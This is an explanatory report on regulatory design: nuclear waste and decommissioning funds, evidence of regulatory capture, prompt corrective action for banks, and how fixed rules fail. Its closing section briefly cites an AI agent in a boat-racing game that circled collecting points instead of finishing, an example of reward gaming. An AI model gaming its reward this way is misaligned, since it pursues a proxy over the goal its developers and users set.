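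Paying for the delay is much easier because it needs no yearly vote. Utilities have sued the government for leaving the fuel at their plants, and as Cawley (2015) told Congress, the damages come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court awards. In 2024 the department expected to owe another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion, nearly as much as the Nuclear Waste Fund holds. Hezir (2011), in a paper for a federal commission on nuclear waste, suggested collecting the fee only as Congress spent it, which would at least have kept the money out of the general budget.

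The fee was effective at raising money. Utilities had to pay it for thirty years, and it brought in tens of billions of dollars. But the rule did not require Congress to spend any of the money, and the fuel is still at the reactors, including many that closed long ago.

### Saving to dismantle reactors

Money for dismantling American reactors, by contrast, is outside the federal budget, so Congress doesn't have to approve its release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, requires each owner to guarantee a minimum amount, usually through a trust that the owner doesn't control and that invests in shares and bonds.

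The NRC calculates the minimum from the reactor's size. For a pressurized-water reactor with a thermal power of P megawatts, between 1,200 and 3,400, it is

(75 + 0.0088P) × (0.65L + 0.13E + 0.22B)

in millions of dollars. L, E and B are the costs of labour, energy and burying low-level waste, each relative to 1986. A reactor of 3,000 megawatts would have needed $101 million in 1986. Suppose, using invented figures, that labour and energy now cost 3 times as much and burial 12 times as much. The second bracket is then 4.98, and the minimum is $505 million. If burial charges doubled again while the other costs stayed put, the minimum would jump to $773 million.

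Owners therefore have to track changing costs. NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning* requires a report on each reactor's funding at least every two years. The commission last updated the cost factors in February 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC report updates decommissioning cost guidance* (2025). The formula still excludes the cost of storing spent fuel and clearing buildings that are not radioactive. The NRC can also make exceptions, as when it let the owner of Vermont Yankee, a closed plant, use some of its dismantling money to manage spent fuel.

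American dismantling trusts held $100 billion in 2024, almost 100 percent of estimated costs, according to the investment consultant Callan. Two years earlier they held 82.5 percent of estimated costs. Most of the improvement came from a 58 percent rise in US share prices, so a fall in share prices could reverse it.

Early closure is another danger, because a trust loses years of growth before the work is due. Take a reactor that needs $560 million and has $400 million. At 2 percent a year above inflation, the most the NRC normally lets owners assume, the trust will reach its target in 17 years. If the plant closes tomorrow, the owner can add money or wait. The rules allow 60 years for dismantling, and NRC staff counted earnings during that period when they judged whether funding was adequate, according to the agency's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor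 Licensees* (2025). Waiting lets some of the radioactivity decay, which makes the work safer, but a fund can then be judged adequate while a contaminated building stands for decades longer.

### Sweden recalculates every three years

Sweden pays for waste disposal and reactor dismantling from one fund and expects the fee to need correcting. Every three years the industry's waste company, SKB, estimates all remaining costs. The Swedish National Debt Office reviews the estimate and proposes a fee for each reactor owner, and the government decides. In *Proposed nuclear waste fees for 2024–2026*, the office recommended higher fees, ranging from 4.5 öre per kilowatt-hour at Forsmark to 8.6 at Ringhals (100 öre make a krona). The average in 2025 was about 8 öre, or 0.8 US cents. That is about eight times the old American fee, though the Swedish fee also covers dismantling.

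Suppose a reactor owner has 50 billion kronor in remaining costs and a 30 billion share of the fund, and its reactors will produce another 400 billion kilowatt-hours. Ignoring interest, it must pay the missing 20 billion through a fee of 5 öre per kilowatt-hour. If the next estimate puts costs 10 percent higher, the gap grows to 25 billion and the fee rises by 1.25 öre to 6.25. If the same 5 billion error were found when the reactors had only 100 billion kilowatt-hours left to produce, the fee would rise by 5 öre, and once they close, it can't raise any more money.

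Regular recalculation therefore works best early in a reactor's life. Swedish owners must also provide guarantees for fees they have not yet paid and for unforeseen costs. SKB puts these guarantees at 81 billion kronor. The fund held 82.9 billion at the end of 2024, according to the Swedish National Debt Office's *How is nuclear waste management to be financed*. If the American fee had worked this way, the Department of Energy would have had to recalculate it about ten times before 2014, and owners would have had to provide guarantees.

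The Swedish government can still relax the terms. The Debt Office's proposal for 2027–2029, sent out for comment in June 2026, repeats the principle that the industry, not future taxpayers, should pay. But the government also wants new reactors, and the first company to build them could face the whole fixed cost of a new waste programme, about 122 billion kronor. World Nuclear News' *Swedish state to take stake in nuclear development firm* reports that the government wants authority to take on a share of that cost until other companies join.

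Sweden has also made more progress with the waste itself. SKB began building a repository at Forsmark in January 2025. Finland, which has a similar fund, is further ahead. Posiva, the company building its repository, applied for an operating licence in 2021. Last December the safety authority asked for more time to finish its review, until the end of June 2026.

Better funding rules can explain only part of this lead, because the United States had plenty of money on its books when it abandoned Yucca Mountain. The choice of site probably mattered more. Nevada's governor vetoed Yucca Mountain in 2002, and Congress overrode him. The Swedish municipality of Östhammar, which includes Forsmark, also had a veto, and in 2020 its council voted to accept the repository.

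## How strong is the evidence that regulators with discretion are captured?

Sweden's nuclear waste fund depends on officials who revise its fee every three years, starting from a cost estimate prepared by a company that the industry owns. Companies have good reason to try to influence officials with that much discretion. Economists have several convincing explanations of how an industry could capture its regulator, but proof that this happened at a particular agency is much rarer.

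### Four routes to capture

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Suppose a lax rule saves each of five companies $30 million and costs each of 100 million households $2, for a net loss of $50 million. Each company would still spend millions to get the rule, while few households would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $2.

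Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, added that officials lose support when they hurt consumers, so they give the industry only part of what it wants. Suppose an industry with no costs earns p(10 − p) at price p, so its profit is highest at a price of 5. If officials gain a unit of support for each unit of profit and lose 4 for each unit of price, their support is p(10 − p) − 4p, which is highest at a price of 3. In this model, capture is a matter of degree, and it weakens when voters pay attention.

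Some of Stigler's own evidence concerned the numerical limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so competed with trucks. An industry can therefore capture a binding rule while legislators are writing it.

Companies also know things that regulators need to find out. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole model an agency that may discover something a company wants hidden, such as that a safety improvement is cheaper than the company claims. Suppose disclosure would cost the company $20 million, and it must spend $4 on favours to give officials $1 of benefit. It can then offer them up to $5 million of benefit to keep quiet. To prevent this, the legislature has to make honest reporting worth at least $5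 million to the officials, or reduce what the company would lose from disclosure. Making policy depend less on the agency's findings would reduce that loss, but the policy would then ignore some useful information.

An official who wants an industry job may be lenient to please employers or strict to show expertise. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found that lawyers at the US securities regulator who left for private law firms had generally pursued their cases harder.

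The last route to capture does not require favours. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), Kwak argues that regulators can adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, respect their status and see them often. This is the hardest route to prove, since a regulator may agree with the industry because the industry is right.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture to do three things:

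- state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could overturn
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it

Capture can be strong, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or weak, where regulation still does some good. A lax inspector or a free football ticket is not enough to show capture. Even a clear regulatory failure may have other causes, such as a small budget or a government that wants more oil.

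Official inquiries into three disasters provide unusually detailed evidence about capture, because investigators could demand internal documents. But the inquiries cannot show how common capture is, because nobody holds an inquiry into a regulator that resisted pressure and prevented an accident.

### Japan's nuclear regulator

Japan's nuclear safety regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose owner, TEPCO, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The plant lost the power it needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

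In 2012, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, set up by Japan's parliament, found that TEPCO and its regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had taken no precautions, but gave it no specific instructions. In the early 1990s, another official body decided that plants need not prepare for a long blackout, and asked the power companies to write the justification. The companies' trade federation also lobbied against mandatory precautions for severe accidents, partly because new requirements might help people suing to close existing plants.

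The commission concluded that the industry had captured the regulators, and its evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test. It documented lax policy and the industry's efforts to keep it lax. The regulators' motives are less certain. The ministry counted 68 former officials who had taken jobs at power companies over fifty years, but this does not show that the prospect of a job changed any decision. A ministry committed to nuclear power might have been lenient even without lobbying.

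It is also uncertain whether a stricter regulator would have prevented the accident. TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but gave the agency that figure only four days before the disaster. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court ruled 3–1 that the state was not liable for damages. The majority reasoned that a seawall based on the forecasts of the time would probably not have kept out the actual wave, which was larger and came from a different direction.

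### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service both collected revenue from offshore oil and regulated the industry's safety. In 2008, the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's Colorado offices had accepted gifts from oil companies. In April 2010, a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 workers. A month later, a second report described a Louisiana inspector who had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there.

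These are the best-known facts about the agency, but they have little to do with the accident. The Colorado office sold oil that companies had handed over as royalties, and the Louisiana inspector worked in a different district from the one that approved the well.

*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, has more relevant evidence. The Minerals Management Service had no rule requiring the pressure test that the rig's crew misread shortly before the blowout. It had tried for years to make companies adopt formal safety management systems, but the industry resisted and the systems stayed voluntary. The commission also blamed a shortage of money and trained engineers, and politicians who cared more about revenue from drilling than about safety.

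Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, doubts that capture explains the agency's behaviour. Elected officials wanted leases and revenue, and the agency delivered them. That seems the better reading, because the inquiries showed that the industry opposed stricter rules but not that its opposition influenced the agency more than the politicians' wishes did. In October 2010, the government made safety management systems mandatory. As Peltzman's theory predicts, the industry had less influence once the public was paying attention.

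### Boeing's work for its own regulator

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to manufacturers. From 2009, Boeing managed a unit of its own employees who checked its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

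*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House of Representatives committee report on the plane's two crashes, found that Boeing had made its flight-control software, MCAS, about four times as powerful during development. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf reported undue pressure.

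This is strong evidence that Boeing acted to get a lenient decision, but deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it. The officials who approved the manual made a bad decision based on false information. The committee came closer to showing capture when it found that FAA managers had twice overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favor, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on another aircraft. However, neither dispute concerned MCAS, and the committee had to infer that the managers were deferring to Boeing rather than making their own technical judgment.

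Delegation also has a plausible public purpose. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that doing all the delegated work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in 2020 that the system was sound. Congress expanded delegation in 2018, as manufacturers wanted, and tightened the system in 2020.

### Genetic engineering after 1976

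In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and sorted others into four levels of laboratory containment. Institutions that broke the guidelines could lose their funding.

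The NIH then relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in. In one experiment, researchers in a maximum-containment laboratory put the DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice almost never became infected. A revision that took effect in 1979 exempted about a third of experiments, and by the early 1980s most needed no advance approval.

The NIH outwardly closely resembled a captured regulator, because it promoted the research it regulated, relied on scientists for information, and loosened its requirements as scientists wanted. But the guidelines began strict, other researchers could check the experiments, and from the end of 1978 members of the public held some of the seats on the advisory committee. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research in the fifty years since. Keeping the original limits would also have impeded production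 of the human insulin that US regulators approved in 1982, because the 1976 guidelines generally prohibited growing more than 10 litres of altered bacteria at a time, far too little for manufacturing.

The historian Susan Wright is more critical. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that scientific and commercial interests shaped the relaxation, and that an influential 1977 meeting concentrated on whether bacteria could cause epidemics and neglected other hazards, including those to laboratory workers. The good safety record doesn't fully answer her, because a poor process can still reach the right result. But unlike nuclear regulators, the NIH could test some of the main fears within a few years, using mice. A tsunami like the one at Fukushima may come once in many centuries.

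### Pressure from the White House

Regulators also face pressure from politicians. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he accused the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" without properly weighing the costs. The order gives the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The deadlines pause only if the applicant is at fault, and caps on the hourly fees the NRC can charge make delays expensive for the agency. Trump also ordered staff cuts and a complete revision of the NRC's regulations within 18 months.

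The deadlines are binding rules on how long officials can deliberate, but they don't limit how much risk a reactor may pose. The NRC can still refuse a licence, but if its staff find a possible flaw in the seventeenth month, they may have to choose between rejecting a reactor that could be safe and approving one that could be dangerous.

Three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner. The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* notes that no president had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency was created in 1975. The email to Hanson gave no reason, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), but a White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders "are rowing in the same direction".

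The firing is poor evidence of capture, partly because some of nuclear power's strongest supporters objected to it. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body of nuclear engineers and scientists, warned that arbitrary removals could delay new reactors. The Breakthrough Institute (2025), a think tank that favours nuclear power, said the firing raised serious questions about the administration's strategy. The president also acted openly and gave a public reason for wanting more reactors, and Congress had told the NRC in 2024 not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. Political pressure could weaken safety as much as capture would, but protecting officials from industry would do little to prevent such pressure.

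The most contested change so far concerns radiation. Facilities must stay below fixed dose limits and also keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with specific protective measures that depend on workers' potential doses. The limit for the general public is 100 millirem a year, about ten chest X-rays. If a facility exposed its neighbours to 40 millirem a year and could cheaply reduce that to 10, ALARA would require the reduction, but the limit alone would not.

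The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity", according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The industry's trade association supports the change and says companies will keep radiation doses low anyway. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned that parts of the proposal could allow higher doses in some cases, though still below the cap.

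The order has affected most of the agency's work. In September, the senior Democrats on the congressional panels that fund the NRC counted 27 sets of rule changes in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They asked what evidence would make the agency restore a requirement it had dropped. The NRC has since set targets for how long public hearings on contested licences should take, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026). The target is about a year in most cases, whereas hearings often took years before. In November, the NRC narrowed its independent safety committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. Both changes could save time without reducing safety, and the NRC says its licensing standards are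 the same. Too little time has passed to tell from accident or exposure records whether safety has changed.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for other commissions

When Trump fired Hanson, it was unclear whether he had the power to. The US Supreme Court removed most of that doubt on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (Supreme Court, 2026). Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court held 6–3 that Congress could not limit the president to firing FTC members for causes such as neglect of duty, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such limits.

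The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but its reasoning extends much further. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a law against private parties, and that the president must be able to fire anyone who wields that power. He pointed to the FTC's authority to write binding rules, decide cases itself and sue in court. The NRC also writes binding rules, and it licenses reactors and fines their owners. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor names it among dozens of commissions that are now likely to become "purely executive agencies". *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) likewise concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of commissions at will.

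The Court did not rule on specialist courts such as the Tax Court. It treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception and, on the same day, let Lisa Cook keep her seat there for now. Roberts also distinguished executive power from powers that are only "investigative and informative". A commission that studies accidents and publishes its findings might therefore keep its protection, though Sotomayor thinks the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, is also at risk.

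Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use their power badly. Knowing whom to blame is little help when harms take decades to appear. Sotomayor pointed out that a president can defeat a requirement to include members of both parties by firing those from the opposing party.

Congress can still protect particular safety limits by writing them into statutes, which a new commissioner cannot change. The NRC's dose limits and ALARA are in regulations, which the commission can rewrite. The Congressional Research Service suggests other options, such as requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before a commission can act. If a five-member commission needed four votes, it could not license anything after a president fired two members and left their seats empty. But it also could not order a safety improvement, and two members could block one even with all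 the seats filled.

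## Do automatic triggers make regulators act sooner?

American bank regulators relied mostly on judgment until a 1991 law specified what they had to do when a bank's capital fell to set levels. Capital is what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything at its recorded value and paid its debts. A bank with assets of $1 billion and debts of $950 million has capital of $50 million, or 5 percent of assets. If losses use up that capital, a government insurance fund has to cover any shortfall in what the bank owes insured depositors.

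### Waiting for interest rates to fall

America's thrifts had lent for decades at fixed rates, so when interest rates soared around 1980 they paid depositors more than their mortgages earned. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), reports that 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982. A commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The fund that insured thrift deposits, which was separate from the FDIC's fund for banks, held $6.3 billion.

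The thrifts' regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, chose forbearance and loosened the capital rule to permit it. The board cut minimum capital from 5 percent of insured deposits to 4 percent in 1980 and 3 percent in 1982. A thrift could also base the requirement on its average deposits over five years. If deposits stood at $100 million for four years and then jumped to $600 million, the average was $200 million. At 3 percent, the required capital was $6 million, or 1 percent of current deposits. When a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one, it could record the shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two thirds of the industry's reported capital.

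Owners of insolvent thrifts had little left to lose, and many gambled insured deposits on property development. The industry's assets grew by 56 percent in three years. When the board tried to crack down in 1984, thrifts, the Reagan administration and influential members of Congress resisted.

The clean-up eventually cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Delay explains only part of the increase from $25 billion, since Congress and several states had also let thrifts make riskier loans, and property prices later collapsed. The $25 billion estimate is also based on the assumption that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by 10 percent. Forbearance was much cheaper for mutual savings banks, which had similar troubles, because the FDIC could afford to close the failing ones and supervised the others strictly.

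Commercial bank regulators were also slow. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards and found that regulators had not gotten about half of them to raise their capital or fix the underlying problem. The regulators preferred to work informally with bankers. GAO judged that they should have used stronger measures in 37 of the cases and proposed "tripwires" that would require action.

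### Five categories and a deadline

In 1991, Congress adopted a version of this idea called *prompt corrective action*. The law sorts banks into five categories by capital. The table shows two of the ratios regulators use, at levels unchanged since 1992. Risk-weighted assets include a business loan at full value but a government bond at little or no value, while the leverage ratio treats all assets alike.

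| Category | Capital, percent of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio, percent | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 5 or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | Needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8 | Under 4 | Must file a plan to restore capital; limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6 | Under 3 | Regulator must also impose measures such as a share sale, a merger or new managers; limits on executive pay |
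| Critically undercapitalized | Any | Tangible equity of 2 percent of assets or less | Regulator must close or take over the bank, normally within 90 days |

A bank that misses either ratio drops to the lower category. Suppose the bank with $1 billion in assets has $50 million in capital, all of it tangible equity, which excludes items such as goodwill. Losses of $12 million would leave it with a leverage ratio of 3.8 percent, so it would have to file a plan. Losses of $21 million would bring the ratio to just under 3 percent, and its regulator would have to intervene more forcefully. Losses of $31 million would bring the ratio below 2 percent, and the 90 days would begin.

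The law leaves some discretion. The bank's regulator and the FDIC can delay closure if they agree that another course would cost the insurance fund less in the long run, and if they record their reasons. Regulators can also treat an unsafe bank as if it had less capital than it reports, but they cannot use this power to place it in the lowest capital category.

### Closed sooner, at greater cost

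Regulators started closing banks at higher levels of reported capital. Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015), in *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, compared commercial banks that failed in 1986–92 with those that failed in 2007–13. In the quarter before failure, capital averaged about −1.5 percent of assets in the earlier period and +1.5 percent in the later one. But the insurance fund's losses rose from about 14 to 24 percent of the failed banks' assets, and neither the banks' characteristics nor local economic conditions explained the increase. Still, the higher capital requirements and the triggers together probably reduced the number of failures.

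The losses were large because a failed bank's assets typically sold for only 75 to 85 percent of their recorded value. Suppose a bank has recorded assets of 100 that will sell for 80. If regulators close it when its capital is 1.5, its debts are 98.5 and the shortfall is 18.5. If they wait until its capital is −1.5, its debts are 101.5 and the shortfall is 21.5. Closing the bank earlier saves 3, which is useful but leaves most of the loss. Some of the apparent improvement in timing may also not be real, because a bank that is slow to admit its losses reports more capital when it closes.

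GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) covers the same crisis up to September 2010. Of the 569 banks that fell into the three lowest capital categories (undercapitalized or worse), 270 failed and only 30 were clearly back in good health by the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without first entering any of these categories. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets for failed banks that had entered one and 29.1 percent for those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is weak evidence about the law as a whole, since all the banks were subject to it and the 25 were generally larger.

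GAO found that regulators had put more than 80 percent of the failed banks it checked on a watch or review list, a median of 631 days before they failed. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. Among later failures, that share fell to about 22 percent. Officials had often seen the trouble but put off acting, and the triggers came too late to make them act sooner.

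Even so, regulators told GAO that the 1991 law helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. The 90-day deadline also gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank, which raised their bids.

Closing banks still earlier might have saved much more. Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, compared 433 closures with a hypothetical stricter regime and estimated that delay accounted for up to $18.5 billion, or 37 percent, of the total cost.

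### Examiners help to produce the number

A natural experiment supports the case for acting sooner. Some state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners, and the federal ones tend to be stricter. Correia, Luck and Verner explain in *Supervising Failing Banks* (2025) that which examiner a bank had as the 2008 crisis began was close to random. Correia and colleagues (2026) estimate that stricter supervision led regulators to close failing banks about 432 days sooner and reduced the cost to the insurance fund by about 9 percent of the bank's assets. These estimates are imprecise because they use only 116 failures, and regulators could plausibly have closed banks anywhere from two months to more than two years sooner. Stricter supervision also reduced loan growth by about 6 percentage points over the following years, which may have hurt sound borrowers.

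Both groups of banks had the same triggers, so the experiment compares strict judgment with lenient judgment, and the difference is large. The triggers still left examiners a great deal of discretion because a bank's reported capital depends partly on what examiners decide. Bankers have some choice about when to admit that a loan has gone bad, and examiners can force them to, so a lenient examiner can delay closure without breaking the rule. Correia and colleagues find that revisions after examinations account for up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

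### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a large bank serving technology start-ups, failed in March 2023 without coming near a trigger. Its customers' deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, but accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses if it intends to hold the bonds until they mature. At the end of 2022 the bank's leverage ratio was about 8 percent, well above the 5 percent it needed to count as well capitalized. Its parent company had about $16 billion in equity and about $15 billion in unrecorded losses on those bonds. Subtracting the losses would have left equity equal to roughly half a percent of assets, far below the 2 percent line.

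On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were set to take out about $100 billion more on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank.

Supervisors with discretion had not prevented Silicon Valley Bank's failure either. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk as early as 2020 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. The bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run, and changed the assumptions in some of its risk models. In August 2022, supervisors rated its governance deficient and began drafting an informal agreement to make it improve. They still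 had not delivered the agreement when the bank failed seven months later.

Barr blamed this partly on a shift towards lighter supervision after Congress relaxed the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. Staff described pressure to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Barr's explanation deserves some caution because he favoured stricter rules and was reviewing his own agency, but the dates alone show that supervisors acted slowly.

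A trigger that counted the bond losses would have caught Silicon Valley Bank months earlier, but it would also have caught many other banks. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos, Piskorski and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a tenth of American banks had larger unrecorded losses than Silicon Valley Bank, relative to their assets. Nearly all of those banks survived. One reason is that low-interest deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, which partly offsets its bond losses.

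### Lobbying over the measure

Once the law sets what happens at a capital ratio of 2 or 4 percent, banks have a strong reason to lobby over what counts as capital or assets. Suppose a bank has capital of 5 and assets of 100: 40 in government bonds with a risk weight of zero, 40 in mortgages weighted at 50 percent, and 20 in business loans weighted at 100 percent. Its risk-weighted assets are 40, and its capital ratio is 12.5 percent. If regulators cut the mortgage weight to 35 percent, the ratio rises to 14.7 percent, although the bank is no safer.

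In July 2023, US regulators proposed new risk calculations that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent. The plan would also have made more banks count unrealized losses on bonds they might sell. Banks fought the plan, including with television advertisements, and by September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, recommended a much weaker version. The agencies adopted neither version.

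The leverage ratio has no risk weights, so banks have less to dispute. But it requires as much capital for a Treasury bond as for a risky loan, and banks have long wanted to exclude Treasuries. Excluding them would raise the ratio from 5 to 6.25 percent for a bank with capital of 50 and assets of 1,000, including 200 in Treasuries.

Regulators allowed this exclusion temporarily during the pandemic. In November 2025 they instead lowered the requirement itself. The main banking subsidiaries of the eight largest US banking groups had needed 6 percent on a broader version of the leverage ratio to count as well capitalized. Under the new rule, in force since April 2026, they need between 3.5 and 4 percent. A subsidiary that falls below its required level faces restrictions on dividends and bonuses instead of losing its well-capitalized status. The agencies estimated that the rule would reduce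 the subsidiaries' required capital by more than $200 billion, but the parent groups' by only about $13 billion.

Small banks may also get relief. Those that qualify for a simpler regime have needed a leverage ratio above 9 percent, according to the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024), but in November 2025 the agencies proposed lowering the requirement to 8 percent.

The episode shows that regulators can weaken a trigger years before any bank reaches it, through technical rulemaking that few voters follow. It does not prove regulatory capture. The regulators argued that the old requirement discouraged large banks from trading Treasuries when markets most needed them to, a concern that many economists share. Barr, who voted against the change, thought it would make bank failures more likely.

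American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reported that bankers also used GAO's 2011 evidence that the triggers work badly to argue that regulators cared too much about capital. GAO itself recommended that regulators consider more triggers.

### When a trigger resists pressure

A trigger is most useful when officials have a reason to put off the response it prescribes. Closing a bank immediately angers its owners and borrowers and puts a loss on the insurance fund's books, while the cost of waiting comes later and may fall on someone else. In *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015) estimated what drove regulators' decisions and found that a wish to defer costs was one cause of delay. A trigger adds much less when officials would act promptly anyway, as they might if the prescribed response were an extra inspection.

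The measure also has to change while regulators still have time to act. The economist Charles Calomiris favours using the market value of a bank's shares. In a presentation, he notes that large banks' market-value capital declined for nearly two years before the collapse of 2008, whereas Citigroup still reported a regulatory capital ratio of 12 percent that December (Calomiris, 2025). Share prices are also harder for a bank to manipulate than its own loan valuations. But they can fall in a panic that has little to do with a particular bank, and a trigger tied to them could make the panic worse.

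Earlier warnings usually mean more false alarms. GAO found that a large increase in a bank's bad loans (one standard deviation) raised its chance of failing within a year from 2.8 to 7.8 percent, so more than nine in ten such banks would survive. Examiners' ratings are better predictors, and can identify about three quarters of the banks that will fail within a year while wrongly flagging just under 1 percent of the others. But only about 29 banks in 10,000 fail in a typical year, so the ratings would give roughly 22 correct warnings and up to 100 false ones per 10,000 banks. An early, unreliable measure can therefore reasonably trigger a mild response, such as stopping dividends or sending in examiners, but it would be reckless to close banks automatically without stronger evidence.

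Finally, the people a trigger constrains should not be able to redefine what it measures. In 1982, Congress let the thrifts' regulator decide what counted as adequate capital, and the regulator used that freedom to keep insolvent thrifts open. The 1991 law is stricter because it sets the 2 percent floor in statute. But it lets regulators define tangible equity, so they could loosen the trigger without changing the number.

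## How do fixed rules fail when conditions change?

Reported capital was a late sign of a bank's trouble from the day the 1991 law took effect. Other rules start out sound and fail only when the world around them changes. They can do so in five ways:

- *The proxy stops tracking the risk.* The link between the two breaks, as it did in the 1980s when money growth stopped predicting spending.
- *Something happens that the rule never mentioned.* The drafters covered the cases they knew about, and a new one falls outside their definitions.
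- *People game the measure.* Meeting the number costs less than reducing the danger, so they meet the number.
- *The limit suits another scale.* The measure still puts cases in the right order, but machines or instruments have improved so much that the old number catches nearly everything or nearly nothing.
- *The prescribed response does harm.* The rule picks out the right case, but the action it requires now makes matters worse.

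Changing the number can fix a limit that was set for the wrong scale, but not one based on a proxy that no longer tracks the risk.

### Supercomputers and tape recorders

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, calls this kind of problem governance misspecification. Its article *The Governance Misspecification Problem* takes the idea from AI research, where engineers who cannot state exactly what they want often reward a system for a proxy that is easier to measure. OpenAI researchers once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A law is misspecified when it relies on a proxy that fails to serve the law's purpose. It may then restrict things it should leave alone, miss things it should cover, or both.

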